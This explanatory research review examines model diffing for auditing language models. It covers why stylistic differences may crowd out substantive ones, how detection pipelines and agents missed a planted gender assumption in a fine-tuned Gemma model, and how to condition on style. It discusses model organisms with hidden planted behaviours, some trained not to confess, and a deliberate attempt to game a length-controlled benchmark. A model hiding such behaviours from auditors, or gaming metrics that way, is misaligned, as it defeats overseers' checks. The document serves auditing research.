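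Frequency affects the ranking even among these stylistic findings. The hypothesis that the preview uses clear headings and sections had a frequency of 87.4% and an accuracy of 70.0%, while the one about tables had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5%. Their separability scores would be 0.35 and 0.11. An auditor sorting by separability would see the headings hypothesis first, although the twentyfold increase in tables is the more reliable finding.

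Nobody knows whether the two versions differ in what they recommend or refuse, so this comparison can't show that formatting hid anything. An update that mainly changed the layout would produce the same list of differences.

### Where the two models disagree most

Kempf and colleagues ran one more test that bears on whether the proposer causes the problem. They used a calculation to choose where to look, so a language model's judgment of what is worth mentioning did not affect that step.

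They took answers written by one model and fed them to both models, word fragment by word fragment. At each position, each model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The researchers scored position $i$ as

$$\text{score}^{(i)} = \frac{\text{KL}^{(i)}}{H_1^{(i)} + H_2^{(i)}}.$$

The numerator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is the sum of their entropies, which measure how uncertain each model is about the next token. Dividing by the entropies picks out positions where the models disagree rather than ones where both are unsure. At the highest-scoring positions, each model continued the text 20 times, and a language model described how the continuations differed.

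Most of the differences were again formatting or small wording changes. In one example, the preview opened an equation with two dollar signs in every continuation, while the stable version always used one. In another, the preview marked its options with heading symbols, while the stable version used bold type.

The score itself favours formatting, so formatting's top ranking is weaker evidence than it seems that the data are to blame, even though no proposer chose the positions. Suppose one model puts 99% of its probability on two dollar signs and 1% on one, and the other model does the reverse. The divergence is 4.5, the entropies add up to 0.11, and the score is about 40. Now suppose the models differ just as strongly in whether they warn the user, but there are ten equally likely ways to begin a warning and ten to begin without one. The divergence is still 4.5, but the entropies add up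 to 4.7 because each model spreads most of its probability over ten openings, and the score falls below 1. These probabilities are invented, but the effect is general. There is usually one way to open an equation and many ways to give advice, so this test would rank formatting first even if the models also differed in substance.

Other methods based on next-token probabilities give mixed results. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, lists tabs in narrative text and whitespace in book formatting among the differences between two sizes of Llama 2. *Diff Mining* claims that small shifts in these probabilities can reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do, even on text unrelated to the behaviour. If that holds up, such methods can find more than formatting. Fine-tuning towards one objective may also be easier to detect than a general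 update like Google's.

### Whether language models read for style

Language models may also pay more attention to style than to content when they read. Most of the recent evidence concerns models that judge which of two answers is better, and it suggests that the problem varies greatly between models.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer written in three styles. JEV, a cheap service that returns only a verdict and its probability, chose the correct answer 85.4% of the time when the styles matched, but 76.6% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. The older finding that language-model judges are misled by style may therefore not apply to the strongest current models.

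In the same study, GPT-6 Astra cost 277 times as much per judgment as JEV, and a diffing pipeline has to judge every hypothesis on hundreds of pairs. Dunlap and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini because of cost, while admitting that it is often wrong. An auditor could use a strong model to propose hypotheses and a cheap one to check them, but the cheap model would then be the less reliable step for substantive differences.

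Some judges may also fail to separate style from substance. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, score answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the scores had a rank correlation above 0.93. A judge that gives nearly the same score for safety as for style is poorly suited to detecting a model that has become less safe but no less polished. Part of the correlation could be real, because a better model may well be better on every criterion. Even if the judges do merge the criteria, the result doesn't show that style dominates the others.

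*JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests that frequency matters. For each attribute of an answer, it reports a "coverage", apparently the share of comparisons to which the attribute applies, and the strength of the attribute's link to the judges' verdicts. Coverage is 65.4 for verbosity and 12.6 for harmfulness, but harmfulness has the slightly stronger link (0.107 against 0.087) and counts against an answer. If coverage has this meaning, judges react to harm when they see it, but they see it much less often than a difference in length.

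None of these studies tested proposers. A judge answers a question that someone else has chosen, while a proposer has to decide what to mention. A model could ignore style when picking the correct answer and still put length at the top of a list of differences, because the prompt asked for differences and length is one.

In their case studies, Pope and colleagues used a proposer that wrote open-ended descriptions of differences. They edited ten facts in a Llama model and compared it with the original. A conventional test based on "Yes" and "No" answers showed almost no change, but the pipeline reported that the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception. So a proposer can detect a substantive difference without being told to look for it. However, many of the prompts were statements about values and personality, which make such differences far more common than in ordinary conversations.

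The proposer also tends to pack several differences into one hypothesis. For example, when comparing a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, it described the original as adding narrative asides, making sweeping or contradictory claims, and occasionally endorsing "problematic statements". The substantive difference comes last, where an auditor who skims could easily miss it.

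## A planted change that went unreported, and whether it was hidden or absent

The clearest published case of a diffing pipeline missing a planted change involves one of the two model organisms that Kempf and colleagues tested, a version of Gemma-2-9b fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. The language-model pipeline listed several real differences between this model and the original, but none concerned gender, and the sparse autoencoder method did no better. A follow-up experiment by the same researchers suggests that the planted change barely showed up in the responses to these prompts. So the stylistic difference that the pipeline reported most often, that the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers, probably wasn't hiding a substantive one.

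### What the two methods reported

| Method | Hypothesis (shortened) | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Fine-tuned Gemma gives much shorter, less detailed answers | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| Language model | Fine-tuned Gemma confidently states made-up or incorrect information | 26.5% | 72.0% |
| Language model | Fine-tuned Gemma repeats phrases, sentences and ideas | 13.6% | 94.1% |
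| Sparse autoencoder | Original Gemma gives more structured explanations | 86.8% | 97.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Fine-tuned Gemma gives shorter answers or summaries, then stops | 32.7% | 96.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Fine-tuned Gemma produces repetitive or nonsensical text | 7.0% | 88.6% |

These findings describe a slightly damaged model that writes less, repeats itself and makes things up. Kempf and colleagues call this "generic quality degradation".

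Neither method reported the planted change. If the only problem were that language models tend to comment on style, the sparse autoencoder should have had a better chance of finding it. But the autoencoder method selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two models, so it also favours common differences.

The fine-tuning had worked. Kempf and colleagues tried example prompts from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which introduced this model organism. When asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", the model assumed that it was talking to a woman.

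### Three explanations for a missing finding

A planted change can be missing from the report because the answers never express it, because the proposer doesn't write it down, or because a later step such as clustering or ranking drops it. Stylistic differences can crowd a substantive one out of the report only if the answers contain that substantive difference.

The wedding question shows how each could happen. Suppose the original model suggests suits for men and dresses for women, and the fine-tuned model suggests only a knee-length dress. The proposer could write "Model B assumes the user is a woman". It could also write "Model B is shorter and covers fewer options", which is just as true, but then the assumption would be lost before clustering. If the proposer mentioned the assumption for only two of the 1,000 pairs, the clustering algorithm would probably treat those observations as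 noise. And if none of the 1,000 prompts asked about anything like clothes, the assumption might never appear in the responses.

The remedy also depends on whether the answers contain the change. If they do, changing the proposer's instructions or the ranking might be enough. Otherwise, an auditor needs new prompts or access to the model's internals.

A researcher can find out which explanation applies by first measuring the behaviour directly, with a judge that has been told what to look for. If the behaviour is there, the researcher can then read the proposer's raw observations on the answers that contain it and trace those observations through the pipeline. Kempf and colleagues did measure the behaviour directly. They considered that it might have been clear but missed by their methods, or that it might not have been clear enough on WildChat prompts. They don't report searching the raw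 observations for mentions of gender.

### Was the assumption in the answers?

They first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each of the 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to reveal an assumption about gender. A high score meant the user's gender was unclear and the answer could noticeably change if the model took the user for a woman. Only 57 prompts (5.7%) scored 4 or more. This is expected, since someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula should get the same formula whatever gender the model assumes.

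Kempf and colleagues drew 200 answers from each model for each of the 57 prompts, or 11,400 per model. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, each classified every answer by whether it assumed a female user. With both judges, fewer than 7% of either model's answers did, and the models did not differ significantly. The overall rate was slightly higher for the original model, the opposite of what the fine-tuning should have produced.

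The pipeline had little to work with, because it had only one answer from each model to each prompt. Even at a rate of 7%, the 57 suitable prompts would yield about four answers per model that assume a woman, if the other 943 prompts yielded none. If the proposer had flagged all eight, it would have attributed about half of them to each model. The rule that 65% of a cluster's observations must name the same model would then probably have removed the finding, correctly, because a behaviour that both models show equally often isn't a difference.

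Better prompts didn't help. From a larger sample of 19,855 WildChat prompts, Kempf and colleagues selected 513 that Claude had given the top score. Gemini 3 Flash again found no significant difference, and the original model's rate was again at least as high as the fine-tuned model's. It is unclear why the assumption appears with the wedding question but hardly ever with these prompts. Perhaps the wedding question is closer to the model's training data.

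The judges were not very reliable, though. For one prompt, which asked for a travel-guide article on what to pack for Morocco, two answers advised modest clothing "especially for women". Gemini 2.5 Flash decided that one assumed a female user and the other was neutral. The two judges also disagreed about which model made this assumption more often on English prompts. For a similar article on staying safe in Morocco, 30% of the fine-tuned model's answers were counted as making the assumption. One of them included the words "As a woman, be especially mindful of how you dress", but that advice is addressed to the guide's readers, not to the user.

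Random mistakes by a judge would make a difference between the models harder to detect, but they probably wouldn't hide a large one across 513 prompts. Length is a bigger problem, because the fine-tuned model's answers are usually shorter and have less room for asides about women. If the judges sometimes count such asides as assumptions, the shorter answers would lower the fine-tuned model's rate and could offset an increase caused by the training. This might explain why the original model had the higher rate, which Kempf and colleagues found surprising. They don't report any adjustment for length, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the difference in length did hide the planted change, but in the follow-up measurement.

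A model can also hold an assumption that its answers don't reveal. Cywiński and colleagues studied a counterpart that assumes its user is a man. When a user asked it, for a survey, "what is my gender?", it replied that it couldn't identify or guess. They then applied the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state partway through its computation into likely next words. "Masculinity" ranked sixth, with "masculine" and "manly" further down. The question is about gender, so some related words might come up in any model. Still, the example supports Kempf and colleagues' suggestion that access to the internals could have revealed the assumption about women.

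Answers from the Qwen model that gives harmful advice differed in length about as often as Gemma's, yet the same pipeline reported the harmful advice, which appeared in only 3.4% of pairs. Frequent differences in length therefore don't always keep a rare substantive difference out of the report. Two models are limited evidence, but the comparison fits the view that Gemma's planted assumption was missing from the answers. The Gemma result doesn't prove that stylistic differences crowd out substantive ones and shouldn't be cited as an example of it.

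### An agent that writes its own prompts

Google DeepMind's diffing agent writes its own prompts, so it could in principle have asked the models what to wear to a wedding, but it also missed the assumption.

The agent has two tools. One sends prompts to both models and returns up to five answers from each. The other ends the investigation. The two models don't remember earlier messages, so the agent can't have a long conversation with them. It sees only their final answers and has at most ten turns. Its instructions are to start by assuming the models are identical, look for a pattern, and then try to break it with different prompts. It should report a difference only if the evidence holds up, and otherwise report that it found none.

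Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times per comparison, with a different starting prompt each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the prompts, which range from naming the capital of Australia to hotwiring a car. Only one concerns someone's appearance, a request to mock an outfit that includes socks with sandals. The agent is instructed to explore broadly and not to rely too heavily on the starting prompt.

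In tests where the planted change was nearly the only difference between the two models, the agent often found at least part of it. Google DeepMind gave one model a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French or never to use the letter "e", only when the user's prompt met a condition, such as being under 30 words long. In one run the agent reported that the model replied in French to prompts of less than about 175 characters, which earned full marks. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. When the two models were identical, it seldom reported a difference.

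The fine-tuned Gemma model was harder. None of the reported differences was the assumption about gender. Google DeepMind gives three examples of what the agent reported instead:

- The original model writes long, structured answers with headings and bullet points, while the fine-tuned model writes a single short paragraph.
- In safety-critical contexts, the original model identifies itself as an AI and states its limits before offering resources, while the fine-tuned model offers the resources without the disclaimer.
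- The original model formats code and explains its solutions, while the fine-tuned model gives unformatted text and only the final answer, even when the prompt asks for formatting.

The researchers checked several of the findings, and these seemed true. The missing disclaimer is arguably more important than the planted assumption, because someone asking for medical help may need to know the limits of the advice. So the agent found more than differences in style. On released Gemini models, it also reported differences in what the models refuse.

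Google DeepMind doesn't report how often the agent's prompts triggered the gender assumption, or whether any run included a question like the one about the wedding. Without this, nobody can tell whether the assumption was again absent from the answers or whether the agent saw it and reported something else.

### When the agent stops

The published instructions suggest one way the agent could end up reporting conspicuous differences instead of subtler ones. The agent is supposed to end the investigation once it has found and validated a hypothesis, and the prompt includes the line "You do NOT need to use all available turns." The final report has room for one hypothesis. In the comparisons of released Gemini models, 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings.

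A run may therefore end at the first difference the agent validates, which is likely to show up on almost any prompt. This is an inference from the agent's prompt. Google DeepMind doesn't report at which turn the runs ended or compare this stopping rule with another.

If a difference in length appears on 83% of prompts, as it did on WildChat, the agent has roughly a 97% chance of encountering it within two prompts. If only 5.7% of the agent's prompts suit the gender assumption, it needs to send about 12 for an even chance of including a suitable one, and by then it may already have filed a report about length. Running the agent 50 times helps less than one might expect, because every run can stop at the same difference.

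Other parts of the instructions work against this. The agent is supposed to look for novel differences and avoid hypotheses so broad that they always apply. "Gives shorter answers" arguably fails both tests, but the agent reported it anyway. The stopping rule also has a purpose, since an agent that must keep going until it has several findings may report noise.

In AuditBench, by contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator agent works until it has written 25,000 tokens and then lists ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeds if any of the ten is right, so a conspicuous side effect uses up only one guess. The two agents' success rates aren't comparable, however, because the AuditBench agent questions a single model and is told that the model has a planted behaviour.

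Google DeepMind attributes the failure on Gemma to the model organism. It suspects that the intended behaviour alone describes such models poorly, because fine-tuning also introduces other differences, some of them more noticeable. It describes many model organisms as slightly "lobotomized" and says ordinary capability tests might have shown this.

This defence is partly fair, because the agent's job was to find true differences and it found some. But an auditor can't require a real model to differ from its predecessor in only one respect. If a developer's fine-tuning also changes the length and layout of responses, an agent that stops at those changes will miss others in the real model too. Google DeepMind examined only one such fine-tuned model before giving the approach a lower priority, so its view of model organisms in general is a suspicion.

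### Why fine-tuning changes more than intended

Fine-tuning usually trains a model to imitate example answers. The procedure doesn't distinguish the behaviour it is meant to teach from the answers' length and layout, so the model tends to learn those too.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found evidence that narrow training spills over in this way. They compared the internal states of 33 model organisms with those of the original models on the first few tokens of random web text. The text was unrelated to the training, but the average difference between the states still pointed to the subject of the training. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". When they amplified this difference, added it to the model's internal state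 and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to promote high-growth stocks.

They suspect overfitting, meaning the model learned its training examples too closely. Every example shared a subject, so the model learned a constant shift towards that subject. Removing the shift made the model worse at predicting its training data and better at predicting unrelated text, which supports the explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the shift, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. The 33 models didn't include the Gemma model with the gender assumption, and the experiment concerned the subject of the training data, so it doesn't directly explain why Gemma's answers became shorter.

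Another cause is that researchers often train a model organism only to install the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two versions of one organism that both showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time. On ordinary chat questions, one answered normally while the other kept repeating itself. Repetition is also one of the faults that Kempf and colleagues' pipeline reported in Gemma. A researcher who checked only the planted behaviour would consider the two versions equally good.

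The paper recommends direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, over plain imitation. It may work better because the two answers in a pair can share their length and layout, leaving the planted behaviour as the main thing to learn. The paper also recommends merging the finished model partway back towards the original, and it warns against arbitrarily mixing in chat data. That warning is slightly at odds with the results of Minder and colleagues, but they mixed in general text rather than chat data and measured traces of the training subject, while the warning comes from work that also measures chat ability.

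These accounts don't explain some side effects, such as the spread of harmful advice from finance to other subjects in the Qwen model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) lists several competing theories of such effects, including that the training data leads the model to adopt a persona, that ordinary learning from the data is enough to cause them, and that they arise from the geometry of the model's internals. Each theory implies a way to predict which datasets will have side effects, but researchers have too few examples to test the predictions.

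### Checking a model organism for side effects

Sheshadri and colleagues looked for side effects in the AuditBench models and report their findings in an appendix. Some of the models had learned a behaviour from 6,000 example conversations. As a precaution, half of these were ordinary chats, included to keep the models' behaviour normal on most prompts.

For the first check, a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the investigator agent at work and flagged any strange behaviour other than the planted one. It found one problem that the researchers could reproduce. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the model under investigation continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's reply as well. Nearly all of these models had gone through KTO, a training method that uses good and bad examples, to teach them not to confess.

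The cause was a bug in the KTO data. On average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer, so the models had learned to write users' messages. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Without this check, an auditor comparing that model with the original would have had a conspicuous difference to report that was unrelated to the planted behaviour.

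They then tested three of the retrained models on four instruction-following benchmarks, where the models kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance. They also compared the three models with the original, using Kempf and colleagues' pipeline and Minder and colleagues' method. They found no more invented user messages, but the models sometimes made up facts they had no access to, such as their own number of parameters. The models also wandered off topic and occasionally produced inappropriate content, in one case a sexual term in an unrelated answer.

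Sheshadri and colleagues consider these faults normal for narrow fine-tuning of a fairly small model. Invented facts also appeared in both of Kempf and colleagues' model organisms, so fabrication may be a common side effect. Fabrication is a substantive difference, so stylistic differences aren't the only ones that could displace a planted behaviour from the report.

A model can keep 95% of its ability to follow instructions and still have all these faults, so a general benchmark may reveal little. However, the check covered only three of the 56 models, and Sheshadri and colleagues say it can't rule out subtler changes. The appendix also doesn't report whether the comparisons found the planted behaviours. Reporting this would have provided a direct test of crowding out, because the researchers knew what they had planted and how often each model showed it.

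### Access to logits or weights

Methods that examine more than the models' answers can isolate some planted behaviours better, but the results depend heavily on how the model learned the behaviour. *Diff Mining*, which compares the two models' logits (their raw next-token scores), counts which tokens fine-tuning boosts most often on ordinary web text. Applied to a model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI training rewards, it found tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score higher if they contain it. It can also pick up stylistic side effects of training. For a model trained on false documents about baking and code, one group of boosted tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the documents' headings. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only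 the strongest component of the change in a model's weights. On AuditBench it greatly improved detection in models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, but hardly helped with models that had learned from example conversations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains about 5% of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. For all five behaviours tested, the model that already had the behaviour showed it more strongly during this training than a control model did, but the tester has to know what to suspect. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, however, did best with a tool that needs no access to the model's internals. The tool has the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, outside the usual chat format. The agent identified the planted behaviour in 58.0% of runs with this tool, against 35.5% with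 ordinary chat alone.

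## Conditioning on known stylistic confounds

Kempf and colleagues report no adjustment for length in their follow-up on Gemma, so the fine-tuned model's shorter answers may have hidden its planted assumption. The usual way to check for this is to condition on length, which means comparing the two models only among answers of similar length. If the models still differ in their warnings, advice or refusals, length alone can't be the reason. An auditor can condition on formatting or tone in the same way.

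### A worked example

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers from an old model and 1,000 from a new one, and counts how many contain a caveat, such as advice to see a doctor. Of the old model's answers, 80% are long, compared with 20% of the new model's. For both models, half of the long answers and a tenth of the short ones contain a caveat.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers with a caveat | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
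| Short answers with a caveat | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All answers with a caveat | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The new model looks much less careful in the bottom row only because its answers are shorter. The 24-point gap disappears among answers of the same length.

If the new model instead put a caveat in only 20% of its long answers, its overall rate would fall to 12%. The models still wouldn't differ on short answers, but they would differ by 30 points on long ones, a gap that length can't explain.

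An auditor who wants a single adjusted figure has to choose a mix of lengths. If both models wrote 80% long answers, as the old one does, their rates would be 42% and 18%, a gap of 24 points. If both wrote 20% long answers, as the new one does, the rates would be 18% and 12%, a gap of 6 points. Both figures are correct, so it is safer to report the rate for each length.

Conditioning can also reveal a difference that the overall rates hide. Suppose instead that 20% of the old model's answers are long and 80% of the new model's are, while the new model still puts a caveat in only 20% of its long answers. Both models then have an overall caveat rate of 18%. An auditor who looked only at that figure would see no change, although the new model's long answers include a caveat less than half as often as the old model's.

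### Checking a hypothesis and proposing one

In these examples, the auditor is already set up to count caveats. A proposer has no such target, so conditioning has to help it differently. If two answers have the same length and layout, the proposer can't report that one is shorter or has more headings. It has to describe something else or report no difference. That might make it more likely to report a substantive difference, but it could also report another stylistic one, such as word choice.

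Researchers can condition on style in at least five ways: training a control model, matching answers, rewriting them, adjusting the results with a regression, and dropping stylistic features from a sparse autoencoder. Control models, matching and rewriting change what the proposer reads, and dropping features changes the list of candidate differences. Regression only adjusts the results for existing hypotheses, so it can't recover a difference the proposer never wrote down.

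The main published tests didn't measure whether conditioning on style helps a proposer find substantive differences. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested regression and a form of stratification, but only for scoring models. Jiang and colleagues tested the selection of autoencoder features for grouping and searching texts. Kempf and colleagues' pipeline doesn't include a step for conditioning on style. The case for control models and rewriting rests on reasoning and on experiments with other aims.

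### A control model with the same style

A developer can separate the effects of style and content in the training data by training a second model on harmless examples in the same style. For the Qwen model that gives risky financial advice, the developer would take the same questions, write sound answers of the same length and tone, and fine-tune the original model on them. The auditor would then compare the risky model with this control model instead of the original. Both models should write short answers, so brevity should mostly disappear from the list of differences. Some of the general damage that fine-tuning causes, such as repetition, should disappear from the list too.

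This requires training the model, which an outside auditor who can see only its answers usually can't do. It also suits a model organism with one small training set better than a commercial update that combines many changes. Even for the Qwen model, the harmless data would be hard to write. Sound financial advice usually mentions risks, which makes it longer. An overconfident tone is also part of what makes the risky advice risky, so a writer who matched it too closely would produce bad advice again.

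The comparison also misses any harm that the style causes. If training on short answers makes a model leave out warnings, the control model will leave them out too, and the two models won't differ in this respect. The auditor should also compare the control model with the original.

Google DeepMind came close to a style-matched comparison without training a model. The researchers planted small changes, such as a different Python indentation, by letting a model answer normally and then having it rewrite the answer "with minimal other stylistic edits" if the prompt and answer met the conditions for the change. The changed answers should therefore have differed from normal ones in little except the planted behaviour. A researcher could plant reckless advice in the same way and test whether a proposer finds it. Shortening all the changed model's answers in a second run would show how much a difference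 in length hinders the proposer.

### Matching and stratifying

Matching keeps only the pairs whose answers are similar in style. Stratifying keeps all the answers but sorts them into groups, such as short, medium and long, and compares the models within each group. Both methods need only the answers and let the auditor give the proposer unedited text.

Few pairs have answers similar enough in length to match. Length was the most conspicuous stylistic difference between the two Qwen models. Kempf and colleagues' judge saw it in 82.6% of the test pairs, which leaves about 174 of every 1,000 pairs in which the answers might count as alike. Harmful advice appeared in 3.4% of all pairs. If it is equally common in the matched pairs, only about six of them would contain it, compared with 34 in the full set, so matching would discard most of the evidence of harm.

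The matched pairs are also likely to be unusual. Two models with very different habits will write answers of similar length mostly when the question leaves little choice, as when someone asks for the capital of Australia. Such pairs are unlikely to reveal that one model gives reckless investment advice.

Stratifying has a similar problem. Dubois and colleagues describe a version that computes one result for pairs in which a model's answer is longer than the baseline's and another for pairs in which it is shorter, then averages the two. The fine-tuned Qwen model's answer was longer in only about 5% of pairs, according to the judge, yet those pairs would count for half of the average. Dubois and colleagues warn that such estimates can quickly become unstable when a group is small. Conditioning on several features at once makes the groups smaller still. For example, five bands of length, three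 tones, and the presence or absence of headings produce 30 groups.

In causal inference, the requirement that the groups overlap is called positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that, for length, positivity requires every model to produce at least some long and some short answers. If one doesn't, the paper suggests prompting it for longer or shorter answers. An auditor could do this by asking both models for about 150 words. But the instruction may change the behaviour under study, because a model that has to be brief may leave out a warning it would normally give. A model may also ignore the instruction, as the fine-tuned Gemma model did with formatting requests.

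Another option is to draw many answers to each prompt from both models and keep the pair, one from each model, that is closest in length. This takes more compute, but it doesn't change the prompts and may keep some questions that would otherwise be dropped.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

A third model can rewrite both answers in the same plain style before the proposer reads them. This keeps every prompt in the comparison and works on closed models. It works best for formatting differences, since the rewriter can turn bullet points into sentences without changing the recommendations.

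Length is much harder to equalise. If one answer makes ten points and the other makes two, a rewriter can match their lengths only by cutting content from the longer answer or padding the shorter one. Either would change the substance the auditor wants to compare. Rewriting is therefore a poor way to remove the length difference between the two Qwen models.

Rewriting can also erase hedging that carries meaning. A rewriter meant to produce direct prose may turn "this mole is probably harmless" into "this mole is harmless". If the old model wrote the cautious version and the new model wrote the unhedged one, the rewritten answers would be identical, and the proposer would not see a dangerous change. A rewriter trained to be careful may instead add a warning to both answers, and may also tone down the harmful advice.

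The auditor can reduce these risks by telling the rewriter to keep every claim, recommendation, refusal and expression of doubt. A second model can then list them in the original and rewritten texts and flag any that don't match. If both models treat "probably" as filler, the second can miss its removal, so a person should read a sample.

Even careful rewriting probably leaves traces of style, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could still recognise most chatbots from paraphrased answers. But a classifier can use patterns that nobody would think to describe, so rewriting might make style inconspicuous enough for a proposer without removing it completely.

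### Regression with style terms

Regression can estimate how much of a result is associated with style and how much is not. Dubois and colleagues developed a version for AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo judges whether a model's answers to 805 instructions are better than a baseline model's. The judge favours longer answers, so a model can raise its score by writing more. They used regression to estimate what the score would be if both models' answers had the same length.

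For an instruction $x$, let $z_m$ be the answer of the tested model $m$ and $z_b$ the answer of the baseline $b$. They model the probability that the judge prefers $z_m$ as

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The logistic function converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the general difference between the models. The middle term, the effect of length, divides the difference in length by its typical size. The tanh function then flattens large values, because an answer that is already much longer gains little from a few more words. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently.

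After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. This average is the length-controlled win rate.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its adjustment for response length by asking models to be concise or detailed. The raw win rate of the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when told to be detailed. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjusted scores also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on people's votes, although with 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

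Dubois and colleagues compared regression with two simpler corrections:

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation when the prompt asks for brevity or detail | Points gained by cutting bad answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Averaging over longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

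The last column comes from an attempt to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the bad results all came with short answers, a simple regression attributed them to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Dubois and colleagues then added a penalty that makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and to length second. This reduced the predicted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

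A fine-tuned model can produce the same pattern without anyone cheating. If its harmful answers are nearly all short and its few long answers are harmless, a regression may attribute the harm to brevity.

Others have since extended the idea to more kinds of style. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adjusted Chatbot Arena's rankings for length and markdown formatting, which changed the order of the models. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Like AlpacaEval's, these adjustments are for ranking models by how much people or judges prefer them.

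An auditor could adapt the method by predicting whether an answer shows a given behaviour instead of whether a judge prefers it. For the caveats in the first worked example, the formula would be

$$P(\text{caveat}) = \text{logistic}(\alpha + \beta \cdot \text{new} + \gamma \cdot \text{long}),$$

where "new" is 1 for the new model's answers and "long" is 1 for long answers, and both are otherwise 0. The fit gives $\gamma \approx 2.2$, which means that long answers have nine times the odds of containing a caveat, and $\beta = 0$, which means that the model makes no difference once length is accounted for. In the second example, where only the long answers lost caveats, this formula would spread the loss over long and short answers alike. The auditor would need to add a term for the combination of "new" and "long" to see where the change occurred.

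The adapted method would let an auditor use all the pairs and adjust for several features at once. It could also improve the ranking of hypotheses, since a claim that depends on length would move down the list. But regression still needs overlap. As *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* points out, AlpacaEval doesn't check whether each model has produced both long and short answers, and its estimates may be poor when one hasn't. With the two Qwen models, the prediction for equal lengths would depend on a few unusual pairs and on the assumed shape of the curve. Matching would at least show the auditor how few pairs are left, whereas regression gives an estimate however few there are.

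### Dropping stylistic features

A sparse autoencoder's features have written labels, so an auditor could remove the features with stylistic labels and compare the models on the rest, without rewriting any answers or discarding any pairs of answers.

Jiang and colleagues showed that choosing features by label can direct an analysis away from the most obvious pattern in a set of texts. When they grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems using ordinary embeddings, the groups followed the problems' subjects, such as money or time. When they used only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups followed how the solutions were written. In a separate search for unexpected correlations between features, they ignored features with syntactic labels because these were less interesting.

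They did not drop stylistic features when comparing models, and several of the largest differences they found were stylistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases such as "Of course!" 50.9 percentage points more often than the next closest model, and GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38.1 points more often than the next closest. Deleting stylistic features would be a natural extension of their method, but the effect on model diffing is unknown.

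Feature labels don't reliably separate style from content. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 different tones and checked which features changed most. For a casual tone, the top feature was about slang and informal speech, but for an "organized" tone it was about question-and-answer transitions in educational content, and for an "imaginative" tone it was about groups gathering to share stories. An auditor who deleted only features with stylistic labels would keep the one about sharing stories and could mistake a change in tone for a change in subject.

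A substantive difference can also be mistaken for a stylistic one. Grok-4 more often added disclaimers about the reliability of its information, with phrases such as "not a doctor". Someone sorting the features could easily classify these disclaimers as tone and remove a difference that matters for safety.

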